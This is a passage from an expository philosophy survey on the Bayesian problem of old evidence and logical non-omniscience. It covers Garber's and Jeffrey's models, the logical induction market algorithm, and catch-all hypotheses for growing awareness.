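Garber proves that the requirement doesn't bring omniscience back. Even in a language with infinitely many sentences of the form "A entails B", some probability function obeys the requirement and gives every one of them a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. He also proves that an agent who is already certain of E can become more confident of T on learning that T entails E. This is possible whatever intermediate credences the agent starts with in T and in "T entails E", as long as T and E are logically unrelated within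 the small language.

In Garber's numerical example, the agent is certain of E, which leaves four outcomes with positive probability:

| | "T entails E" is true | "T entails E" is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent starts with a credence of 0.4 in T. Learning the entailment removes the second column, and the credence in T becomes 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

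The size and direction of the change depend on the numbers in the table. If the totals were the same but the top left cell were 0.16, T and the entailment would be independent, and credence in T would stay at 0.4. If that cell were 0.1, credence in T would fall to 0.25. Credence in T rises exactly when the agent thinks the entailment is more likely if T is true than if T is false (here 0.75 against 0.17). An agent can reasonably think this even though the entailment is a matter of mathematics, because a true theory with a definite consequence for Mercury's orbit must get the orbit right, while a false one may get it wrong.

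### Whether the new sentence means "entails"

Garber's requirement is weak. As he admits in a note, it would also hold if "A entails B" simply meant "A and B". Van Fraassen argues that a sentence about entailment should also obey some form of conditional proof, the rule that anyone who supposes A and derives B from it may conclude that A entails B. In terms of probability, his condition is roughly that if B is certain given A, and would remain so whatever the agent learned, then the agent is certain that A entails B.

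With this addition, the repair fails. An agent who is certain of E remains certain of it after any conditioning, so E is certain given T whatever the agent learns. The agent must therefore already be certain that T entails E, and cannot discover this later. Van Fraassen proves more generally that "A entails B" would always have the same probability as "it is not the case that A is true and B false". The only way he sees to avoid this is to consider the credences the agent might have had without knowing E.

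Garber can answer that the physicist who enters the sentence into the calculator and sets the initial credences also gives the sentence its meaning. That seems a fair description of how a physicist would use the calculator. But then the physicist's judgment, not the formal theory, determines most of the effect of learning the entailment.

In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), Eells objects to what Garber's agent still has to know. The agent has Boolean omniscience within its small language, yet it may doubt "everything that is F is F" if that sentence was entered as a single unit. It may even be certain of a complicated "if A then B" while doubting that T entails E, although A and B have exactly the same logical forms as T and E. Eells thinks that what a rational person must know should depend on how complex the logic is. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss consequences because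 their reasoning resources are limited, and restricting their language doesn't represent this.

In the digit case, for example, the agent can condition on "the axioms entail that the digit is odd", but it then learns the result of the calculation all at once. The steps don't appear in the model unless someone adds them as further sentences.

### Whether learning the entailment must raise credence

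Garber shows that credence in T can rise, but not that it should. Also in 1983, Jeffrey offered conditions under which it must. The important one is that learning that T has some definite consequence for the phenomenon, whether E or "not E", would not lower the agent's credence in T.

Let a be the agent's credence in "T entails E" and b its credence in "T entails not E". Both are above 0, and the agent is certain that at most one of these sentences is true. Since E is known, T must be false if it entails "not E". If T has a definite consequence and is true, the consequence must therefore be E, which gives:

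P(T given "T entails E") = ((a + b) / a) × P(T given that it entails E or "not E")

The fraction is greater than 1, and by Jeffrey's condition the last term is at least P(T), so credence in T must rise. For example, if a and b are both 0.2 and the last term is 0.3, learning that T entails E raises credence in T from 0.3 to 0.6.

Eells objects that an agent who has no idea how the calculation will come out might well have a equal to b. The condition then requires credence in T to at least double, which is impossible if it starts at 0.6. John Earman made the same criticism in 1992. Jeffrey had appealed to Newton, who was encouraged that his theory would have consequences for the tides even before he knew what they were. Sprenger (2015) answers in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* that this is a reason to work on a theory rather than to believe it, since a theory that makes more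 predictions has more ways of being wrong.

Credence in T can also rise when Jeffrey's condition fails. Eells imagines a pessimist who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise implications for Mercury's orbit and expects those implications to be wrong. Hearing only that the equations made a precise prediction would make this person less confident in them, but hearing that the prediction matched the observations would make the person much more confident. In other cases, learning that a theory implies a correct result should lower credence in it. Jeffrey's example is a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. One would suspect the theory of being inconsistent, since an inconsistent theory implies everything.

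Eells concludes that no single formula will pick out all the right cases, and that Bayesians should study particular episodes instead. Whether ordinary evidence should raise credence in a theory also depends on what else one believes, so this problem isn't specific to Garber's approach.

Later proposals replace entailment with a looser relation. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) use two sentences, one stating that T satisfactorily explains E and the other that T's nearest competitor does. They give four conditions under which learning the first sentence raises credence in T, whatever the probability of E. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, propose that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we know. Sprenger combines Garber's approach with subtracting E from the scientist's beliefs. Pregel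 (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that this misses the historical question of how Einstein's confidence rose while he knew about the orbit.

### Whether the orbit or the entailment is the evidence

Glymour accepted that discovering a logical connection is what matters in these cases. But he thought the interesting question was which connections make evidence relevant to a theory, and that changes in degree of belief were at best a side effect.

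Howson objects instead that Garber names the wrong evidence. Einstein wrote in 1915 that he had found an "important confirmation" of his theory in Mercury's motion, and physicists have agreed with him ever since. On Garber's account they are mistaken, because a mathematical result, not Mercury's motion, confirmed the theory. Howson grants that discovering the entailment made Einstein more confident. But a drug might also make someone more confident in general relativity without being evidence for it.

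Howson prefers an older, objective form of Bayesianism, in which P(A given B) measures how plausible B makes A, whatever anyone happens to believe at the time. The background information leaves out the orbit, and the calculation then compares how well each theory predicts it:

odds on T after E = odds on T before E × P(E given T) / P(E given Newton's theory)

General relativity predicts 43 arcseconds, well within the astronomers' range, so P(E given T) is about 1. Newton's theory predicts no excess, and the observed 45 is nine times the stated error away from zero, so P(E given Newton's theory) is tiny. If that probability were one in a million, prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against general relativity would become 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Howson doesn't specify an exact prior and needs only that it not be negligible.

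Leaving E out is harder if the probabilities are meant to be somebody's beliefs. Eells notes that knowing E might once have saved the person's life, in which case they would have no credences without it. Van Fraassen doubts that we can say what physicists would have thought of Einstein if nobody had noticed Mercury's orbit, since the history of astronomy would have been very different. Howson avoids these puzzles by not describing anyone's beliefs, and he says that his calculation was almost certainly not Einstein's reasoning. He also keeps logical omniscience, which he considers an idealization no worse than those of deductive logic. His account therefore explains why the orbit supports the theory, but not what changed in Einstein's mind in November 1915. Garber's account explains that change better.

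Eells tries to connect the two questions by counting E as evidence for T if learning E raised the person's credence in T in the past. Sprenger replies that, on Garber's account, learning the entailment raised the credence, so E itself still doesn't count as evidence for T.

### Where the theory came from

In Garber's model, T is in the language before the agent learns what it entails. That fits Einstein in November 1915, when he had his equations and was working out their consequences. But a physicist in 1900 had no sentence for general relativity, and so could have no credence in "general relativity entails the observed orbit". In a note, Garber assumes that a new hypothesis can enter the language at any time, and that the agent then gives it a credence, perhaps based on how it relates to known evidence and to older hypotheses. He offers no rule for choosing this credence or for taking probability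 away from the older theories. If those theories already had all the probability, the new one would start at 0 and stay there.

The missing rule matters most when someone invents a theory to explain a known fact. Garber and Eells agree that the fact cannot raise the theory's probability later, because the inventor knew from the start that the theory would account for it. Suppose a doctor remembers five patients whose symptoms nobody could explain. If a colleague describes a new disease, and the doctor realizes a week later that it would produce exactly those symptoms, Garber's method can represent that realization. But if the doctor thought of the disease to explain the five patients, there is no later realization to represent, and their symptoms can count in its favour only through the initial probability the doctor gives it.

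A universal prior gives every computable theory a weight from the start, so it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter's defence of such priors, applies them to old evidence. *Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the argument by saying that general relativity is too concise to contain hidden information about Mercury, whereas a theory rigged to fit the orbit would need a longer description. This is a good reason to trust Einstein's theory over a rigged one. But the argument leaves out the work of inventing the theory and doing the calculation, because an agent with a universal prior never has to do either.

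Reserving some probability for theories that nobody has thought of would at least leave room for the invention of a new one. In modeling the calculation, logical induction goes further than Garber's small language because it assigns probabilities to the sentences of a whole formal language. A known fact can then begin to count as evidence for a theory while the connection between them is still uncertain.

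## Logical induction: a market that prices unproved sentences

Garber's agent learns about one entailment at a time, in a language of a few sentences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a full formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities day by day as proofs come in. In one example, almost identical to the digit case, a computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and an observer knows what the program does but hasn't had time to find the answer.

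Hacking and others had suggested relaxing the rules of probability until somebody proves the relevant entailment. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what credence to have before the proof. They treat credences as market prices and require that no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited money by trading at those prices.

### Sentences, proofs and traders

A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm publishes new prices every day and must buy or sell shares at those prices. As in de Finetti's betting scheme, prices serve as credences, so a price of $0.50 for "the digit is odd" means a credence of one half.

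Each day, a slow theorem prover outside the market adds to a list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The price of a sentence should become sensible long before the prover reaches it.

A trader is a computer program that places orders each day based on prices up to and including that day's. It must be efficiently computable, meaning the number of steps it takes on day n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, it can buy less and less as a price rises towards $0.30 and then gradually begin to sell, but it can't jump from buying to selling.

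Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every world that is still open, because the prover will never settle some sentences and the shares in those will never pay out. A world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that is consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and with everything proved so far. It can violate entailments that the prover hasn't reached. Early on, the digit is 3 in some worlds, 7 in others, and even both in some. These worlds are much like Hacking's personally possible worlds, with Boolean omniscience built in.

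A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds not yet ruled out on each day, are bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" were $0.50 every day, and a trader bought one share a day. If the prover proved the sentence on day 10, the trader would have risked at most $5. After that, each new share would bring a guaranteed gain of $0.50, and the total would grow without limit.

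A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for $5 in total. If the prover then proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world, even if neither A nor B can be proved.

### Two ways to make money

Suppose A costs $0.55 and "not A" costs $0.35. A trader that buys one share of each pays $0.90. Exactly one of the shares is worth $1 in any world, so the trader gains $0.10 whatever A means. If the gap were this large on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat the purchase and gain without limit. The criterion therefore allows a gap of $0.10, or of any smaller fixed size, on only finitely many days. On a particular day, though, the prices may well break the laws of probability.

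The second trade uses sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7," where n is very large. Suppose the market prices each sentence at $0.04 when it first comes up. A trader that buys one share in each of a hundred sentences pays $4 and, if about a tenth of them are true, eventually collects about $10. It can limit its losses by waiting for the prover to settle its earlier shares before buying more. If the price were $0.15, a trader could profit by selling instead. Traders can't profit in either way when prices are close to $0.10, so the market must approach that price for these sentences before anyone has computed the digits. By the same reasoning, the price of "the digit is odd" approaches $0.50. Once the prover reaches a particular digit, the price of its sentence moves to $0 or $1.

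This result assumes that no efficient method can select a group of digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If a quick calculation could identify many digits that were at least 7, a trader using it would profit until the price of "odd" for those digits was near two thirds. The market therefore deals with the problem of choosing a comparison group, which arose when digits were treated as repeated trials. Each trader can bet on its own grouping, and the prices must prevent all of them from exploiting the market.

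### Building the market

It isn't obvious that any program can set such prices, since there are infinitely many traders and each responds to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can, by the following construction:

1. List the traders. Pair every program with every polynomial time limit, and cut off any program that exceeds its limit. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
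2. Cap their losses. Give each trader one copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. Scale down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some open world.
3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2 to the power −(k + b). The weighted budgets sum to $2, so the large trader can never lose more than that. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would gain without limit, and so would the large trader.
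4. Find prices at which the large trader can't profit. Its orders for the day are a known function of the prices, so the algorithm can choose the prices to suit them.

Step 4 uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem is applied to an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, and neither kind of trade can make money. The algorithm tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough to an unchanged set that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, its gains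 total at most $1. The large trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

### What follows from the criterion

The proof of each main result shows that some trader would get rich if the market lacked the property being proved.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least $0.20 each time. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so the prices of theorems approach $1 and the prices of sentences that the axioms refute approach $0. The market is therefore logically omniscient only in the limit, which it never reaches.

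A logical inductor can give theorems high prices before the prover reaches them. A much simpler program, which gives every sentence probability 0 and changes this to 1 once the sentence is proved, would also get the theorems right eventually, but never ahead of the proofs. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, one per day, whose proofs get longer and longer. As n grows, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the prover won't reach that theorem for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

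"Logical Induction" also gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms don't prove that it does so for every input. On day n, the output for input n isn't yet available, but the market's prices for the three possible outputs add up to nearly $1. The individual prices can still change as other evidence comes in. The agent in the two-outcome model of the digit lacked this kind of partial competence, since it had no opinion about anything connected with the digit.

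If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between $0 and $1. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below $0.50, another below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on, without spending more than $1 in total. If the price sank to $0, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares, each worth $1 in some open world.

The market can also price sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below $0.50". As with the sentence about a person's own credence, every price is wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues require continuous orders because a trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50 would profit at any price. They prove that the prices of such sentences approach $0.50 as n grows.

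These sentences reproduce Putnam's construction, in which each bit is chosen to make the predictor wrong. His argument still applies to the market, which never learns to predict whether the sentences are true. But their price gets so close to $0.50 that no efficient trader can make unlimited money from the error.

### What the guarantees leave out

The criterion doesn't restrict any particular price on any particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to $0. In the digit case, the market can't keep pricing "odd" at $0.99 for digit after digit. But it can do so for one digit, which may be the only one a person has to bet on, and Pettigrew's rule had the same weakness.

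There is also no useful guarantee of how quickly prices converge. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test a sentence by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price ever fell outside the margin after the calculated day. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would find a proof. If it weren't, its limiting price would be below $1, so the price would eventually fall outside some margin. One could therefore decide, for any sentence, whether it was a theorem of arithmetic, which logicians have proved that no program can do.

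The algorithm is extremely slow because each day it searches blindly through possible price lists and checks them against a growing number of traders. It also can't focus on a question that somebody needs answered. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, and compare it to Solomonoff's mixture as a theoretical standard. Its advantage over the mixture is that a program can calculate each day's prices, given enough time.

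### Why this is not conditioning

Each day, the algorithm computes a logical inductor's prices afresh from the traders' orders instead of rescaling the previous day's prices. The prices needn't obey the laws of probability on any given day. New proofs directly affect the construction only through the traders' budgets. When the prover reaches a sentence, the algorithm rules out the worlds where that sentence is false. Traders that bought the sentence can then bet more, while traders that sold it may run out of money.

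Prices can also change without new evidence from the world, because traders have had more time to calculate. Jeffrey's radical probabilism allowed credences to change without such evidence too, but logical induction requires them to be coherent only in the limit.

Most importantly for the problem of new possibilities, a price of $0 isn't permanent. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above $0 on any day. If the large trader's orders don't mention a sentence or its negation, both cost $0, which no coherent probability function would allow. When a trader starts trading either sentence, its price can rise, whereas conditioning would leave a probability of 0 unchanged.

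The conditional price of A given B is still the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Early on, this ratio can exceed 1 (it is 12 if "A and B" costs $0.12 and B costs $0.01), so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. They prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. One can therefore condition a logical inductor, although it doesn't ordinarily learn that way.

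### Priors that are coherent from the start

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) took the more traditional route in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They ask what probabilities some sentences should have, given the probabilities of others, and look for a prior that obeys the laws of probability from the beginning and can also learn general laws. To do this, they use a condition due to the logician Haim Gaifman. For example, it requires the probability that all ravens are black to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n ravens are black.

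Suppose "all ravens are black" has a prior above 0. The law entails that the first n ravens are black, so:

P(all black given that the first n are black) = P(all black) / P(first n are black)

By Gaifman's condition, the denominator approaches the numerator, and credence in the law approaches 1. Hutter and colleagues prove that some priors allow this kind of learning. These priors can't give positive probability to every consistent sentence, because that conflicts with Gaifman's condition, so Hutter and colleagues use a weaker requirement.

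Such a prior still can't give "the digit is odd" a probability of one half if it gives the axioms of arithmetic a probability of one. Garrabrant and colleagues add that no program can even approximate the prior Hutter and colleagues define, a result Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013.

A logical inductor avoids both problems by giving up some of the ability to learn general laws. In the earlier example of the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market comes to price each instance near $1. But the price of the general statement converges to less than $1, however many instances the prover confirms, because the axioms don't prove it. Hutter and colleagues' agent would become certain of the law. If a program can approximate a method's credences and they are coherent in the limit, they can't always converge to certainty in true generalizations about numbers.

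### Whether the market gains concepts

Someone has to choose the language before the market opens, and each share is tied to a sentence in that language. If the language can't describe the new disease, traders can't buy shares in any sentence about it, so the market leaves the disease out just as the doctor's original list did.

The language can be very large, however. Arithmetic can describe the behaviour of any computer program, so if someone has coded the patients' symptoms as numbers, the language already has a sentence about any pattern of symptoms that a program can detect. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest letting some basic sentences describe the bits of a webcam image, so that one market could learn about mathematics and the visible world together. But the coding still determines what the shares can be about, as it did for Solomonoff's mixture.

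Traders can start betting on sentences they had previously ignored, as long as the language already contains them. Suppose the language has a term for influenza B, but no trader has used it. "The patient has influenza B" and its negation then both cost $0. This resembles a doctor who has never considered influenza B more than one who has ruled it out, since the second doctor would give the negation a high price. When traders begin to use the term, awareness grows only in a limited sense, because whoever built the language had already supplied the concept.

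New traders also keep entering. Suppose trader 4,000 bets that patients with both a certain rash and swollen joints will soon develop a fever. If these are signs of the undescribed disease, the trader will profit and the price of "fever" for these patients will rise. The market will then predict fevers much as a doctor who knew the disease would. But the pattern is in the trader's program, and the market has no share in "the patient has the disease" unless the language already had a sentence for it.

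### Traders as scientific theories

Traders in some ways resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do. Solomonoff's hypotheses are all under consideration from the start, each assigns a probability to every observation, and they compete for a single unit of credence. Scientists consider only a few of the possible theories and spend much of their effort inventing others. A theory of the tides needn't predict anything about digestion, and it can succeed alongside a theory that does. Similarly, most traders haven't yet entered the market on any given day, and a trader can specialize in one kind of sentence.

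Traders may also be a good way to represent theories that are useful but not exactly true. Taken literally, "the Earth is a sphere" implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre. Mountains show that this is false, so the sentence should get a credence near 0. Yet a trader that bet as if the Earth were a sphere would do well on most questions about distances between cities. Its accumulated winnings would then measure something like the degree of truth of its model. A Bayesian can reply that the proper hypothesis is "the Earth is a sphere to within one per cent", which can be exactly true. This reply requires people to know how to state the approximation, which is harder when they haven't yet found the theory's faults.

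One of the market's four gaps as a model of science is that it gives a new trader no credit for old evidence. A trader earns money only from bets it makes after it enters, so a trader based on general relativity that entered in November 1915 would earn nothing from the known orbit of Mercury. A universal prior gives old evidence full credit. Scientists usually give it some credit, but less than they give a successful prediction, because the inventor may have built the theory to fit the known facts. One can't simply calculate what the new trader would have earned had it entered earlier, because its orders would have changed the prices.

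The price of a sentence stating the theory might still rise when traders discover that the theory explains the orbit, which is closer to Garber's case. But in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the algorithm, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say it is unclear whether logical inductors take advantage of old evidence.

Another gap is that a trader needn't contain a model of anything. The trader that buys A and "not A" together for $0.90 makes money without any view about A. A trader with a good model also needs a betting strategy, and a poor one could lose the money the model would have earned.

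Wealth is also a doubtful measure of truth, because traders compete for it. If a successful trader split its money among a hundred nearly identical copies, each would have a hundredth of the wealth but be just as close to the truth. And a trader that is right when the market is wrong can earn more than one that is right about more things but usually agrees with the market.

A trader's wealth reflects its past success to some extent, but the role of wealth in setting prices depends partly on an arbitrary choice of list. The construction weights each trader by its position on a list, and the proof works for any computable list that includes every efficient trader. A copy of a trader that loses its whole budget stops trading, but copies with larger budgets carry on, so the algorithm never rejects a trader for good. Winnings let a trader place larger orders without having them scaled down, but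 they don't increase its weight.

The remaining gap concerns where new theories come from. Scientists often repair a theory that has made one false prediction, and the repaired version keeps most of the credit for the earlier successes. A trader can adjust its bets in response to its record, but it can't pass its winnings on to an improved successor. New traders also enter in an order fixed before the first day, regardless of what earlier ones have discovered. One could let traders invest in one another or influence which traders enter next, but nobody has shown that the guarantees would still hold.

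## Reserving probability for what nobody has thought of

A doctor can reserve some probability for new diseases, even though they don't arrive in a fixed order like the new traders in a logical inductor. Suppose the doctor assigns 0.55 to flu, 0.35 to a cold, and the remaining 0.10 to "neither of these". Philosophers call this last entry the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, proposed it in 1970 as a way for scientists to use probabilities while keeping an open mind.

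When a colleague describes a new disease, the doctor moves part of the 0.10 to it:

| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cold | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| New disease | not listed | 0.04 |
| Catch-all | 0.10 | 0.06 |

John Earman called this "shaving off" in 1992. With the original list, the doctor had to lower the probability of "flu or cold" from 1 to make room for the disease. With the catch-all, no old credence has to change, because the disease was already included in "neither of these". As Aronowitz puts it, the catch-all turns expansion into refinement. Since the disease starts above 0, later evidence can raise its probability by ordinary conditioning.

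The catch-all doesn't help in the digit case, because "odd" and "even" already cover every possibility and the person is unsure which is true.

### Evidence and the catch-all

To condition on a symptom, the doctor needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes it, which statisticians call the hypothesis's likelihood. Suppose the patient has a rash, which occurs in 2% of flu patients and 4% of cold patients. Let x be the proportion of patients with neither illness who have a rash. The result depends heavily on x:

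| x | Flu | Cold | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The probabilities of flu and cold are in the ratio 11 to 14 in every row, so the doctor can still compare them. But the probability that the patient has something else could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80.

The doctor can't look x up, because it is an average over every other illness, weighted by how probable each one is, and some of those illnesses have never been described. Romanovskiy contrasts this with a pregnancy test, where the only alternative to "pregnant" is "not pregnant" and the manufacturer can measure the false positive rate. Nobody can measure how probable a particle decay would be under all the unwritten rivals to the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. The average likelihood of the listed hypotheses can be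 a poor substitute, because a new theory can differ sharply from its predecessors. Special relativity makes it certain that the speed of light is the same for every steadily moving observer, while the average probability of this under earlier theories was lower.

The 0.10 also needs a defence. Scientists judge a new theory's initial plausibility partly by its simplicity and scope, and they can't judge the simplicity of a theory they haven't seen. Patrick Maher replied in 1995 that people can still have opinions about the next theory in a field. They might doubt that it will be simpler than existing ones, or they might rather bet that it is false than that it is true. Romanovskiy finds it hard to believe that anyone has such opinions about the seventh theory from now. He grants that the history of science is a reason to give the catch-all a high probability when the question is what matter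 is ultimately made of, but it gives much less guidance on whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas.

### How much to move

The doctor moved 0.04 to the new disease, but 0.01 or 0.09 would have been just as consistent with the rules of probability. A policy of always moving half of what is left would give the first new disease 0.05, the second 0.025 and the tenth about 0.0001. Earman worried that theories proposed late would start with too little probability to have a real chance. Strong evidence can overcome a low start, since a symptom 10,000 times as probable under the tenth disease as under its rivals would bring it to about even odds. It is harder to defend giving the tenth disease such a low start only because nobody described it sooner.

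Earman also complained that shaving off leaves the probabilities of the old theories unchanged, whereas some new theories reduce credence in their rivals as soon as they appear. His example is special relativity, which competed with theories by Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham. He objected to the possible reply that Bayesian theory covers only normal science and that such episodes are revolutions outside its scope. If a revolution is any redistribution of probability from the catch-all, he argued, revolutions happen all the time and the theory covers hardly anything.

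### Leaving the number blank

Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) build a full method, open-minded Bayesianism, on this advice in *New theory about old evidence*. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive.

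Let τ be the prior probability of the catch-all, which the inspector leaves unspecified. If she considers the two named hypotheses equally likely at the start, each has a prior of (1 − τ)/2. Five positives have probability 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, in a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, in a careless one. The odds after the tests are therefore:

P(careless given results) / P(careful given results) = 0.00032 / 10⁻¹⁰ = 3,200,000

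The factor (1 − τ)/2 cancels, and so does the total probability of the results, the only term that contains the catch-all's unknown likelihood. The inspector can therefore compare the named hypotheses without knowing anything about the rest.

However, both hypotheses made the results very improbable, which prompts her to think of a third. Perhaps the test strips were contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. She now gives this hypothesis a prior, as if it had been on the list from the start, and rescales the others, keeping their old ratio. If all three priors are equal, the results favour contamination over a careless kitchen by 1 to 0.00032, or 3,125 to 1. Evidence she already had can thus support a hypothesis she has only just thought of, which is what physicists wanted to say about Mercury's orbit.

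Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend calculating with τ in this way only when a new hypothesis arrives. Otherwise, the agent works with credences conditional on the named hypotheses. For example, the doctor's probability of flu, given that the patient has flu or a cold, is 0.55/0.90, or about 0.61. This avoids Earman's worry about a shrinking reserve, because the reserve has no stated size.

Those who leave the probability of the catch-all (the hypothesis that the truth is not on the list) unspecified accept that the agent then knows only what to believe assuming the truth is on the list. That is enough to choose between two named theories, but often not enough to choose what to do. Suppose a doctor has listed flu and a cold, and isolating the patient would be a waste of time for either but essential for an unknown infection. Whether to isolate depends on the probability of the catch-all, which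 the doctor has not specified.

Retroactive credit also has a drawback. An ordinary Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to merge eventually with those of the true hypothesis, if that hypothesis is on the list. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because there can be an endless supply of false hypotheses tailored to the data. After each patient, someone could propose a theory that fits all the patients so far perfectly but gets the next one wrong. If every such theory receives full credit for the old cases, the doctor may keep preferring the latest one to the truth. A repaired version of the method restores a form of the guarantee by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did. Under that rule, the five positive tests would no longer favour contamination,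 and the inspector would have to test more dishes.

Neither version extends the list of possible observations. Wenmackers and Romeijn define a hypothesis by the probabilities it assigns to the possible test results, and the catch-all contains every such assignment that no named theory has produced. The hypothesis "the strips are contaminated" was therefore in the space before the inspector thought of it. A new kind of observation would require a new space. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave open whether a space chosen at the outset could be rich enough for every later theory.

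### Whether every discovery is a refinement

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, denies that the catch-all gives Bayesians any reason to change their theory. She defends an orthodox version, in which credences obey the laws of probability and change by conditioning, and the outcome space covers everything that is possible, whether or not the agent has thought of it. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. As in the doctor's case, the algebra must also contain "neither", whether or not anyone expects a discovery. When the person hears of short stories, "neither" splits into "stories" and "something else again". In de Canson's view, all awareness growth is refinement of this kind, in which one learns to tell apart possibilities one had lumped together.

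Critics of the catch-all argue that it has no content, so nobody can tell how evidence bears on it. De Canson answers that people often know a good deal about a hypothesis without knowing its content. If someone who loves experimental literature gives you a book, it probably isn't anything as ordinary as a novel or a poetry collection. Physicists who know how many past theories failed may reasonably expect their own to fail. Ordinary hypotheses can also be obscure. A lay person told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "something else". The laws of probability don't distinguish catch-alls from other propositions either, since "it won't rain" is also whatever remains after considering rain.

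This is a good answer to the claim that catch-alls can never have a reasonable probability, but it helps less with the likelihoods. The person can use the giver's taste to judge how probable "neither" is, but not how probable a 300-gram parcel would be if "neither" were true. De Canson points out that many ordinary hypotheses have unclear likelihoods too. She suggests that a set of probability functions might represent both cases better than a single one, though she doesn't develop the idea.

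Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, think that a catch-all misrepresents the agent's perspective. They build the outcome space only from propositions the agent is aware of, and expand it when the agent becomes aware of more. Their example is a filmgoer who thinks tonight's film will be a thriller or a comedy and then realizes that it could be a drama. De Canson objects in *On Algebra Relativisation* (2024) that before this realization, the filmgoer would have credence 1 in "thriller or comedy" and should be willing to bet their life on it. That is absurd, because being unable to name a third genre is different from believing that there isn't one.

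Romanovskiy answers a similar argument by pointing out that the offer of a bet changes the situation. To understand the bet, the filmgoer has to consider how it could be lost. That adds "neither" to the list, and they can then refuse. He regards a credence of 1 in the listed options as a working assumption rather than a settled conviction. This reply works for bets that somebody offers, but a doctor who orders tests only for flu and colds is already risking the patient's health without anyone proposing a bet. So de Canson seems right that a theory of good decisions needs the catch-all even when the agent isn't thinking about it.

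De Canson concedes that refinement doesn't fit an agent who is convinced that the list is complete. Suppose a doctor believes that an illness can only be flu or a cold. On the orthodox theory, this doctor has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. De Canson classes the mistake as a failure of logical omniscience, an old problem that awareness growth doesn't make worse. In her second article, she considers a space of whatever the agent takes to be possible, much like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. But the doctor's space would then contain no "neither flu nor a cold" possibility to split, so discovering a third illness would expand the space rather than refine it.

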